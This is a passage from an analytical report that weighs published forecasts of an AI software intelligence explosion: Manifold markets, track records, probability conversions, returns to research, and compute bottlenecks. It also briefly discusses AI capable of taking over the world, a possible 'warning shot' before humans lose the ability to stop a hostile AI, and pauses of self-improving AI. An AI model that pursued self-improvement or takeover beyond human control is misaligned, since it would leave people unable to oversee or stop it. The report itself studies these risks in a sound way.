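The quartiles imply rough probabilities. In November 2024, the forecasters gave about a 25 percent chance that the gap would be a year or less. By July 2025, the chance was between 25 and 50 percent, and probably about a third if the probability was spread smoothly between the lower quartile and the median. They also gave a 12 percent chance that the gap would exceed 50 years.

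The one-third probability is close to Lifland's 30 percent for getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, but the interval here starts with the first weakly general AI. Such an AI might still be unable to do AI research, so the interval could include years of ordinary progress before any feedback loop begins. Companies could also add hardware throughout. In October 2025, the median forecast for the first weakly general AI was September 2027.

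The estimated gap also depends on the endpoint. A related question about the first superintelligent "oracle", a system that answers questions, had a median of 22 months, with a range from 5 to 159. That is about ten months shorter than the gap to superintelligent AI, though some of the difference may be due to a partly different group of forecasters.

### Markets with a handful of traders

Manifold is a play-money prediction market where anyone can write a question. Its question *Software Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* stood at 66 percent in February 2026, the highest figure for an event with that name. It resolves as yes only if, within a five-year period before 2040, better software makes AI at least 100 times more effective on the same hardware and AI is doing most of the intellectual work of frontier AI research by the later part of the period, with 50 to 80 percent as a rough minimum.

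Existing trends would satisfy the first condition. If training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, as Epoch AI estimated, it improves 100-fold in 53 to 60 months. Most of the uncertainty therefore lies in the second condition and in a further requirement that AI-driven software progress be the main cause. Progress could meet all three requirements without accelerating, so the 66 percent does not contradict Ho's 15 percent estimate for a 100,000-fold gain in one year. The market's creator will decide the outcome and, under the rules, should choose "no" if the cause is ambiguous.

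The market's probability carries little information because only about seven people had traded by February. Two months earlier, when there were five traders, Manifold showed 54 percent. Two more traders and roughly 90 units of play money moved the probability by 12 points.

A somewhat busier market, Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?*, had about 20 traders in February 2026. It requires both superintelligence and major social, political or environmental disruption within six months of the first AGI. Its prices implied a 20 percent chance of this happening before 2030 and an 84 percent chance of it happening later or never, which adds up to 104 percent. They also implied a higher chance of a takeoff before 2025 than before 2026, even though the second period includes the first and both dates had already passed. In a busy market, traders would have corrected such errors for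 an easy profit.

The resolution rule is the bigger problem in Manifold's *AI Progress Trajectory from 2028 to 2033*. In March 2026, about seven traders put the probability of "hyperexponential" progress, which the creator linked to a real self-improvement loop, at 24 percent. But the creator proposed to judge this from a loose mixture of AI companies' revenue, the state of the economy and benchmark scores, and revenue could grow fast because companies sell existing models to more customers. The 48 percent estimate in December 2025 on Manifold's *5-Year Superexponential Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* is even weaker evidence, because the market had only one trader.

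### Whose forecasts have held up

Track records offer another way to decide whether to trust experts or superforecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought both groups together in a tournament with 169 participants. The two groups performed about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which covered subjects from AI to nuclear war, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

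On AI, experts have recently forecast better than superforecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to raise the superforecasters' 8 percent, since their event has a deadline and depends partly on how soon AI can do research. It is a much weaker reason to change estimates of what happens after full automation, because forecasts about that period can't be checked yet.

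People who expect rapid progress have a better recent record on research benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was mostly accurate on five benchmarks related to AI research. Epoch AI described the typical participant as a junior AI professional who expected human-level AI by 2040 and worried about the consequences. The same forecasters misjudged some of AI's wider effects. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated how much public attention AI would get.

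AI forecasters may soon make it much easier to ask better questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that they now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, and that prediction markets and Metaculus cover only a small sample of topics. But he lists conditional forecasts as an unsolved challenge. Most estimates of a software explosion are conditional on full automation, so there are no past results for testing human or AI forecasters.

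## Converting between conditional and unconditional probabilities

Most estimates of the probability of a software intelligence explosion are conditional on AI having already taken over all AI research, so they don't give the chance of an explosion by a particular date. Calculating that also requires the chance that automation comes early enough and the chance that nobody stops or slows what follows. Multiplying Greenblatt's estimates for automation by the end of 2028 and for the feasibility of the feedback loop gives about 15 percent, before accounting for the chance that someone stops or slows it. Greenblatt has not stated that number himself, and few of the other published estimates can be combined even this well.

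### The chain of probabilities

The chance of an explosion by a given date is:

P(automation early enough) × P(loop is feasible, given early automation) × P(nobody stops or slows it, given both)

The formula is exact if each probability is conditional on the events before it. The product can't exceed the smallest of the three probabilities. For example, someone who assigns a 26 percent chance to full automation by the end of 2028 can't consistently assign a 40 percent chance to an explosion that follows automation and happens by the same date.

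"Early enough" matters because an explosion takes time. Suppose full automation speeds up software progress to 8 times its normal rate, which is Forethought's median estimate, and the rate then holds steady. Reaching Greenblatt's threshold, a 500-fold gain in effective compute, would take about eight months. Full automation would have to arrive by about the end of April 2028 for the threshold to be reached by the end of that year.

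Clark's forecast rises from 30 percent by 2027 to roughly 60 percent by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. If the extra 30 points are spread evenly over 2028, the chance by the end of April is 40 percent. Starting the calculation from 60 percent instead would overstate the chance of a completed explosion in 2028 by half.

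### A worked example for 2028

In April 2026, Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 was "perhaps 26%", almost twice his earlier figure. He defined full automation as the point at which firing every human would slow research by only about 5 percent. He gave 30 percent for parity, a weaker milestone. In early 2025 he had put the chance that the loop was feasible at roughly 50 percent, then raised it to about 60 percent.

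| Automation by the end of 2028 | Feasibility | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 15% |
| 26% | 50% | 13% |
| 26% | 60% | 16% |

These products are only illustrations, because Greenblatt made the two forecasts more than a year apart and didn't tie the feasibility estimate to automation by 2028. They give the probability that automation arrives by the end of 2028 and the loop could then sustain itself, but the explosion itself might come in 2029 or later.

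Neither input accounts for a deliberate slowdown. The feasibility estimate excludes one by definition. Greenblatt said his automation forecasts include ordinary regulation but probably leave out aggressive policies to slow AI, and that leaving them out was possibly a mistake.

In his post with Mallen, he gives a 75 percent chance that AI capable of taking over the world will be feasible before 2040 and a 60 percent chance that it will exist in practice. Those figures imply an 80 percent chance that such AI will exist if it is feasible, which gives a rough idea of how large the allowance might be. Applying the 80 percent to his 15 percent would lower it to 12 percent. But the 80 percent may not carry over, because a software explosion is only one route to such AI and his forecast covers AI that arrives at any time before 2040.

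Lifland's forecasts are easier to multiply because he made them together and they share a milestone. In December 2025, AI Futures Project reported that his median date for the Automated Coder was mid-2032 and that he gave a 60 percent chance of superintelligence within three years of that milestone. Multiplying 50 percent by 60 percent gives a 30 percent chance that the Automated Coder arrives by mid-2032 and superintelligence follows within three years, by mid-2035 at the latest. He also gave a 10 percent chance of the Automated Coder by mid-2027 and a 30 percent chance that superintelligence follows within a year, for a 3 percent chance of both. Both results allow for hardware growth, so they are not estimates of a software-only explosion.

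### Why the factors are not independent

All these calculations take an estimate that is conditional on automation at any date and apply it to automation by a particular date. If early automation makes a strong feedback loop more likely, the products are too low.

There are good reasons to expect that link. Early automation would suggest that AI research needs less compute or fewer new ideas than many people think, and either would also help the loop. Software would probably also be further from its limits when automation arrived. Greenblatt thinks shorter timelines go with faster takeoff. If parity came in mid-2028, he would expect a shorter wait than he otherwise would for AI that beats top experts at remote research.

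In the AI Futures Project's model, the chance of acceleration at least as steep as in the April 2025 forecast is 17 percent across all simulations, but 35 percent in those where a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. If one simulation in ten reaches that milestone in 2027, the probability of both events is 10 percent times 35 percent, or 3.5 percent. Multiplying by the unconditional 17 percent instead would give 1.7 percent, about half the correct answer. The modellers built in part of this link by assuming that AI that improves quickly at coding also tends to improve quickly at research taste.

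Kokotajlo has doubts about this link partly because he guesses that, in a later takeoff, the first methods to succeed might use compute very inefficiently, leaving automated researchers a lot to improve. If he is right, the products for early dates are too high.

The chance of interference depends on the other two factors in more complicated ways. A faster explosion gives governments less time to react, but clear signs of one give people more reason to stop it. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that its models might soon improve themselves and urged an industry-wide pause, Fortune reported.

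The blogger Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that if the United States decided today that it wanted a pause and approached China, the talks would have a 15 percent chance of producing a well-designed one. He calls this "kind of a crazy hypothetical", since he doesn't expect the current administration to try. The chance that talks begin and succeed under present conditions is therefore well below 15 percent.

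Alexander's estimate, however, excludes scenarios in which an AI disaster or near-disaster has frightened people as much as the September 11 attacks did. He gives a 50 percent probability that such a "warning shot" will happen before humans lose any plausible chance of stopping a hostile AI. A company could also slow down without a treaty. The probability of interference after full automation is clearly above zero, but this evidence isn't enough to give a usable estimate.

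The two corrections could roughly cancel out. If feasibility were 65 percent for automation by the end of 2028 and the chance of no interference were 80 percent, Greenblatt's 26 percent would give 13.5 percent, compared with 13 percent from the simple product.

### Which thresholds imply which

The thresholds also have to match before probabilities can be multiplied or compared. The table uses Forethought's assumptions that effective compute has been growing tenfold a year and that software provides half the progress.

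| Threshold | Gain in effective compute | Time allowed | Software progress needed, compared with its normal pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought: three years of progress in one | 1,000 times | 1 year | 6 times |
| Greenblatt: more than 500 times above trend | 500 times | No limit | No minimum |
| METR: six years of growth in two | About 1 million times | 2 years, before 2029 | 5 times with normal hardware growth, 6 times without |
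| Clark: AI research with no humans | None required | By the end of 2028 | No minimum |

Forethought's threshold of three years of total AI progress is equivalent to six years of software progress, so a threefold speed-up in software would not meet it. If software progress tripled in speed, AI progress as a whole would run at 1.5 times its normal pace with hardware fixed, or twice its normal pace with hardware growing as usual.

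METR's threshold counts growth from hardware, but this makes it only a little easier to reach. At the normal rate, hardware would contribute a tenfold gain over the two years. Software would still have to contribute a 100,000-fold gain, which means improving at five times its normal pace.

If hardware stayed fixed, progress that met METR's threshold would also meet Forethought's, because at least one of the two years would have to contain three years of progress. But if hardware were growing, software could improve about 316-fold in each year, which would meet METR's threshold but not the 1,000-fold gain in one year that Forethought requires.

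Meeting Forethought's threshold doesn't guarantee meeting METR's either. One explosive year followed by a normal one would bring four years of progress, not the six that METR's threshold requires. The explosion might also come after 2028.

A 1,000-fold gain that meets Forethought's threshold also meets Greenblatt's 500-fold threshold, if Greenblatt meant the total gain. "Above trend" could also mean above the level that normal progress would have reached by then. If normal progress were tenfold in a year, a 1,000-fold gain over that year would be only 100 times above that level. Greenblatt describes his threshold as roughly five years of algorithmic progress, which fits the total gain better. The reverse doesn't hold, because a 500-fold gain spread over three years would meet Greenblatt's threshold but not Forethought's.

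An explosion that begins at full automation requires AI that can do research without humans, so Clark's 60 percent is an upper limit on his chance of such an explosion by the end of 2028. His chance of METR's event could be higher, since progress could triple in speed while people still did some of the research.

Clark's 60 percent and Forethought's 57 percent can't simply be multiplied to get a 34 percent chance of an explosion. The AI in Clark's estimate only has to be able to build a successor, so it could fall well short of the large, fast workforce that Forethought starts with. Multiplying the two figures would also leave out any pauses and the time the explosion itself takes.

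### Working backwards from the superforecasters' medians

Readers can reason in the other direction with METR's survey, because participants gave probabilities both with and without a condition. The superforecasters' median rose from 8 to 18 percent when they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects.

If E is the speed-up and C is the condition, the law of total probability states that

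P(E) = P(E given C) × P(C) + P(E given not C) × P(not C)

The last term can't be negative. For one forecaster who gave both medians, this sets an upper limit on the chance of the condition:

P(C) ≤ 8 / 18 ≈ 44%

The chance of the condition equals this limit only if a speed-up is impossible without the condition. If that forecaster gave a speed-up a 4 percent chance even when AI failed at the month-long projects, the chance of the condition would be 4/14, or about 29 percent. The experts' medians of 20 and 20.5 percent give a limit of 98 percent, so they barely constrain the chance of the condition.

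But these are medians across several people, and medians don't have to obey the rule. Here are three invented forecasters who all think a speed-up is impossible without the condition:

| | Chance of the condition | Chance of a speed-up, given the condition | Overall chance of a speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Forecaster B | 80% | 18% | 14.4% |
| Forecaster C | 10% | 80% | 8% |
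| Median | 80% | 18% | 8% |

Each forecaster's estimates are consistent, and the last two medians match the superforecasters' real ones. Yet the median chance of the condition is 80 percent, far above the supposed limit of 44 percent. The overall median comes from C and the conditional median from B, so dividing one by the other combines two people's views. Using averages doesn't solve the problem, because the average chance of the condition is 60 percent and the average conditional chance is about 34 percent. Their product is about 21 percent, while the average overall chance is 9 percent.

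The 44 percent is therefore what a forecaster who gave both median answers would have to believe, not what the group believed. Applying the rule to each participant separately would avoid this problem. METR says the Forecasting Research Institute's full write-up includes each participant's change in forecast under the different conditions.

Subtracting one median date from another can be similarly misleading. Greenblatt's median date for AI that beats top experts at remote research is about 3.5 years after his median date for parity. But his median estimate of the time between the two is only about 1.75 years, assuming parity comes before 2035. He explains that each step has some chance of taking very long, and that these chances add up over several steps.

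Estimating takeoff speed from the gap between two median dates tends to make takeoff look too slow. Suppose two successive steps are each equally likely to take one, two or six years, independently of each other. The median for each step is two years, but the median for both together is seven. Subtracting two from seven gives five years for the second step, more than twice its actual median.

### Alexander's gap between human-level and superhuman AI

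On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also forecasts how long AI will take to get from human-level to clearly superhuman ability. The period starts when AI can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and ends when AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields, though different systems can excel in different fields. He gives a 25 percent chance that this takes less than a year, a 50 percent chance of less than four years, and a 75 percent chance of less than ten.

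These numbers must partly reflect his view of the loop, because he gives self-improvement as the reason the gap might be short. But he bases his median mainly on the pace of past progress. In many fields, AI has gone from below a child's ability to expert level within a few years, and he thinks the remaining distance to genius is smaller. In chess and Go, programs took a few years to go from beating professionals to beating everyone. A short gap could therefore come from ordinary progress, including progress from extra hardware.

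The law of total probability shows how little the 25 percent reveals about a software explosion. The result depends on how likely a gap of under a year would be with an explosion and without one:

| Chance of a gap under a year, with an explosion | Chance of a gap under a year, without one | Implied chance of an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 7% |
| 80% | 10% | 21% |
| 50% | 5% | 44% |

Alexander doesn't give the numbers needed to choose between these rows. He calls the speed of self-improvement "one of the biggest blank spots" in his model, because nobody knows how research would progress with far more AI talent than compute. He thinks self-improvement could fizzle out completely or "go vertical".

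His forecast does limit what else he could believe. Suppose he accepted Forethought's 57 percent chance of three years of progress in one, and the explosion began at the same time as his gap. He would then have to give such an explosion at most a 44 percent chance of making AI clearly superhuman within the year, since 25/57 is about 0.44. This is coherent, but it means he would expect three years of progress to fall short of that level more often than not.

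However, the explosion and Alexander's gap may not start at the same time. AI could automate AI research before it can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, in which case much of the explosion might be over before the gap begins. A long gap would then be compatible with an explosion that had already faded.

Multiplying probabilities is also a risky way to put a date on his forecast. He gives a 25 percent chance of human-level AI by 2027 and a 25 percent chance of a short gap between human-level and superhuman AI, which multiply to about 6 percent. But he cites self-improvement as a reason to expect both early human-level AI and a short gap, so his views probably imply a joint probability higher than 6 percent.

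Alexander also forecasts when AI could produce a century's worth of new technology in one year if it controlled its own laboratories and factories. He gives a 25 percent chance that AI reaches this level within two years of human-level AI and a 50 percent chance within ten. This forecast is even weaker evidence about software, because he thinks technology may advance only as fast as people can spread each new generation of it and tinker with the results.

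### Estimates grouped by event

Each dated probability in the table's last column is based on a single person's forecasts, because multiplying one person's chance of automation by another's chance of an explosion can produce a number that neither would accept.

| Event | Published estimates | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Progress accelerates after full automation, with hardware fixed | Forethought: 58%. Davidson and colleagues: about 50%. AI Futures Project: 38% of simulations, through research taste alone | No dated probability, because these figures cover automation at any time |
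| Software brings a very large gain within a year of full automation | Forethought: 57% for three years of progress, 18% for ten. Davidson: 10–40% for a 100,000-fold gain. Ho: about 15% for nearly the same event | No dated probability without the same forecaster's chance of automation by that date |
| Software could bring a 500-fold gain after full automation | Greenblatt: about 50%, later 60% | About 13–16% with automation by the end of 2028, before allowing for interference; an illustration that Greenblatt has not stated |
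| AI progress triples in speed for two years before 2029 | METR: 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | Already dated; no estimate for software alone, because hardware counts |
| AI does AI research without humans | Clark: 30% by 2027, over 60% by the end of 2028. Greenblatt, for Redwood Research: about 26% by the end of 2028 | Already dated; only an upper limit on an explosion that follows full automation by then |
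| AI gets from the Automated Coder to superintelligence | Lifland, for AI Futures Project: 30% in under 1 year, 60% in under 3 | About 30% for the Automated Coder by mid-2032 and superintelligence within three years; no estimate for software alone |
| AI gets from human-level to clearly superhuman | Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten: 25% in under 1 year, 50% in under 4 | No estimate for software alone, because ordinary progress and hardware also count |
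| Software improves 100-fold within five years before 2040, mainly through AI research | Manifold: 66% | Already dated; no probability of an explosion, because progress need not accelerate |

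## How returns to research and compute limits drive the numbers

Much of the disagreement among estimates that assume full automation comes from two inputs, the returns to research effort (r) and how well extra AI researchers can make up for a fixed stock of chips. Halving Forethought's central value for r cuts the chance of acceleration from 58 percent to about 27 percent, and doubling it raises the chance to about 90 percent. The evidence on r is too weak to rule out an error of that size. The first attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for chips at AI companies produced two opposite results.

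### How researchers estimate r

Forethought started from figures in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). Estimating r requires records of how efficient some kind of software became and how much research went into it. The simplest method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input, but it can give very inaccurate results unless both have grown steadily for a long time.

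Computer chess shows how wrong an estimate of r from simple division can be. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, measure how much each new version improves its playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted those gains into savings in computing power and measured research effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. Efficiency grew 55 percent a year and testing grew 23 percent, so dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the full equation to 255 data points, allowing for sudden jumps such as Stockfish's adoption of a neural network in 2020, gives 0.83.

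The other four fields had only one data point each, an average rate of progress over several years. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of authors publishing in each field. They started from a very broad assumption about r, with a 90 percent range from 0.03 to 37, and updated it using each field's rate.

| Field | Evidence on progress | Central r | 90% range | Simple division |
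|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 255 data points, 2013–2024 | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | Doubling every 9 months, 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | Doubling every 11 months, 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| Logic-problem solvers | Doubling every 2 years, 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | Doubling every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

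The chess range follows from its standard error of 0.15. The highest value has some of the weakest support, because its two-year doubling time comes from a remark in a paper that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware, combined with the rule of thumb that hardware doubles every two years.

Forethought gave computer vision the most weight because it is closest to modern AI. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts more weight on chess because the data are better. Both choices are defensible, but they lead to estimates of returns to research on opposite sides of 1.

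### Two answers for language models

Ho and Whitfill later applied the single-rate method to three areas of AI research and got central values from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest was 1.89, for language models, with a 90 percent range of 1.07 to 3.21. The 90 percent range was 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning.

The estimate for language models measures research effort by counting papers that combine natural language processing with deep learning. This count leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer relies on residual connections, which owe a lot to work in computer vision. The estimate also required assuming that software improved at a constant rate, although reasoning models may have sped up that improvement.

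Their second method replaces papers with OpenAI's spending on compute and its number of staff from 2022 to 2025. If software has been improving steadily, r is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of the combined inputs:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Here 1.1 is the yearly growth of software efficiency, 1.3 that of compute and 0.85 that of staff, all in natural logarithms. Ho and Whitfill base compute's weight, 0.67, on its share of research spending. So the same technology has an r of 1.89 or 0.96, depending on how one measures effort. They expect that adding academic research to the company figures would raise the estimate, because academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of companies.

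Both values describe a period when compute and labour grew together. In a software explosion only labour grows, so r has to be multiplied by labour's share of the weight. Forecasters have used quite different weights:

| Weight on compute | Used by | r from papers | r from OpenAI's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Greenblatt | 1.13 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | Forethought | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 0.67 | Ho and Whitfill | 0.62 | 0.32 |

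Only one of the six results is above 1. Greenblatt and Forethought reach higher values mainly by counting the benefit of smarter AI researchers, which roughly doubles r.

### Why growing compute may mislead

The correction above assumes that software would have improved in the same way on a fixed stock of chips, only with less research behind it. If past gains depended on bigger computers, as Epoch AI's sceptics argue, the measured r is too high. Chan and colleagues also expect an upward bias.

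The bias could be enormous. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares four measures of how fast AI becomes more efficient. One comes from the experiments in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, but changes whose value depends on scale produced 2,700-fold of it. The remaining gain is only 2.6-fold in 11 years. Dividing each measure by Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research staff gives very different values of r:

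| Measure of efficiency | Growth per year (log) | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed test score, adjusted for hardware | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed performance | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed performance | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic as a forecast, because researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for different ideas. Other omissions, such as gains from later training and from smarter AI researchers, move r in the opposite direction. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

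The equation may also be inaccurate during an intelligence explosion. Economists developed it for inputs and outputs that grow a few percent a year, but an explosion would multiply research labour many times over. Taken literally, the equation implies that unlimited researchers would make unlimited progress instantly, even though experiments take time.

### From r to a probability

Forethought spreads r evenly on a logarithmic scale from a third of its median to three times its median. If the median is m, the chance that r exceeds 1 is ln(3m) / ln(9). Keeping that spread and moving only the median gives:

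| Median r | Range | Chance that r exceeds 1 | Where the median comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2–1.8 | 27% | Half of Forethought's |
| 0.79 | 0.26–2.4 | 39% | AI Futures Project, with Lifland's inputs |
| 0.83 | 0.28–2.5 | 41% | Computer chess |
| 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 58% | Forethought |
| 1.89 | 0.63–5.7 | 79% | Language models, counting papers, with compute growing |
| 2.4 | 0.8–7.2 | 90% | Double Forethought's |

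Near the middle of the table, raising the median by 10 percent adds about 4 percentage points to the chance. The width of the range matters much less. If the range around 1.2 ran from a tenth of that value to ten times it, instead of from a third to three times, the chance would be 54 percent. If it ran only from half to double, the chance would be 63 percent.

The second row is close to the AI Futures Project's own result, in which 38 percent of simulations met the project's condition for self-sustaining acceleration. The near match is partly luck, because the project's model has a different structure and its own distributions. But putting the project's central r into Forethought's formula removes almost all of the gap between the two forecasts.

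### Ten times the pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. They averaged the central values for the three areas, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, or an r of about 1.4. They assumed full automation, research labour that grows in proportion to software quality, and no shortage of compute or data. They also held r constant and started from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency.

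Each doubling of software then raises the pace of progress by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or 1.31 times, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. A tenfold increase in pace takes about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues rounded up to nine and added their lengths:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation leaves out any sudden jump in speed when AI takes over the research, and such a jump would shorten the wait.

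The 17-month figure depends heavily on λ, which the data hardly constrain. When software and research effort both grow steadily, the data show the ratio of λ to β but very little about either one separately. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, and Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic. If λ were 0.6, as Forethought assumes, and r stayed the same, the tenfold increase would take about three years.

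Forethought's central values give a far weaker result, although its r of 1.2 is not much lower. The exponent is 0.05 instead of 0.39 because λ is smaller and compute has half the weight. A tenfold increase in pace would then take 66 doublings, or 20 orders of magnitude, more than even Forethought's highest guess for the limits of software. If compute had two thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill suggest, Chan and colleagues' r of 1.4 would fall below 0.5 and progress would slow from the start.

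### Can researchers replace chips?

All these corrections assume that labour can always make up for scarce compute, though less and less efficiently. That assumption fails if the elasticity of substitution is below 1, because a fixed stock of compute then limits the speed of research. Economists can estimate the elasticity from how companies respond to changes in relative prices. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages and companies then use 2 percent more of it per employee, the elasticity is 2.

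Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions under which the loop accelerates for different values of the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, acceleration requires only that r exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. If it is below 1, acceleration can continue indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They find that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

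The elasticity estimate uses 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. The data include the number of staff, average pay, the rental price of chips and the compute used for training. The paper tests whether companies used more research compute per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

The first version of the analysis estimates an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between research compute and researchers. But models grew so much that the same compute allowed fewer experiments near the size of the largest models. The second version uses those large experiments as the input instead of compute. They became more expensive relative to staff, but companies did not replace them with people, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically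 indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

| Data | Elasticity with compute as the input | Elasticity with large experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu say their checks all give similar results, but the 0.89 is below the threshold of 1 that is decisive in their theory. The second version has a worse problem because they had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

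Better data wouldn't settle how large an experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what they need from models a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. But a fixed advantage like this doesn't remove the bottleneck in the second version. To remove it, researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments as the largest models grew.

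### Davidson's reply

In an April 2025 note for Forethought, Davidson disputes sceptics' use of elasticities of substitution estimated from manufacturing. The ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two in that data, but an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also reflect the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. They tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because businesses need time to reorganise around the more abundant input, and fast AI researchers might do this in days.

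He also has a good answer to the argument that large experiments are the bottleneck. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-full-size experiments has fallen sharply over ten years. Algorithmic progress has not slowed, as it should have if those experiments were the bottleneck.

He argues mainly from how fast a company today could progress with unlimited superintelligent researchers but no extra chips, assuming that labour and compute currently count equally. He finds a maximum below 10 times today's pace implausible, and one below 30 "kinda implausible", because such researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every piece of code. That suggests an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1.

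| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed compared with today | r when AI labour is 900 times the human level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | close to 0 |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 0.1 |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 0.5 |
| 0.87 | about 100 times | 0.6 |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times | 0.8 |
| 1 | no maximum | 1.2 |

The first two columns are Davidson's. The last column combines his assumption with the central values of Forethought's August 2025 model, in which AI labour starts at 900 times the human level. With these values, his reply defends fast progress better than accelerating progress. At an elasticity of 0.83, automation would make research about ten times as fast, but each doubling after that would take longer than the last. To keep r above 1 from the start, the elasticity would have to be above about 0.95. A lower elasticity would be enough if r were higher to begin with. At the top of Forethought's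 range, r would be 3.6 with an elasticity of 1 and about 1.5 with an elasticity of 0.83.

Davidson's estimate of a 10 to 40 percent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in under a year already accounts for compute bottlenecks. He thinks these bottlenecks probably won't matter until the late stages, but that holds only if r is large or the elasticity is very close to 1.

### Adding a bottleneck to the estimate

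Suppose someone accepts Forethought's 58 percent if compute is not a serious obstacle, but is 70 percent sure that compute would prevent acceleration altogether. Their overall estimate would be 0.3 × 58 percent, or about 17 percent. If they instead gave acceleration a 20 percent chance in the bottleneck case, the total would be about 31 percent.

The table combines that credence with different values of r:

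| Median r | No bottleneck | 30% chance of a binding bottleneck | 70% chance of a binding bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27% | 19% | 8% |
| 1.2 | 58% | 41% | 17% |
| 2.4 | 90% | 63% | 27% |

Forethought's 1.2 already includes a discount for fixed compute, so a further discount could easily count the same concern twice. The 8 percent is reasonable only for someone who has separate reasons for halving r and for expecting a bottleneck.

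### More tasks on the same chips

Compute can limit the loop in other ways. Cunningham and colleagues list three separate possible bottlenecks: compute for experiments, for training new models and for running AI researchers. Tadepalli studies the compute for running AI researchers during the period when AI is still taking over research one task at a time.

In Tadepalli's model, AI can improve by becoming able to do more of the tasks in AI research, or by producing more or better work on each automated task with the same compute. An explosion needs both. If AI only improves at tasks it can already do, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If it only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. Progress then slows because new ideas get harder to find while the total amount of AI labour stays the same.

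Each kind of progress has its own r, and both have to exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07 by dividing a weighted average of the four growth rates given earlier (0.92) by the growth of research staff (0.86). The 95 percent range is 0.45 to 2.52. Leaving out the lowest of the four rates would raise the estimate to about 1.26.

For the range of tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth to software. If research tasks vary in length the way METR's test tasks do, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining work. The resulting return is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate of how task lengths vary rests on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and METR's tasks are tidier than real research.

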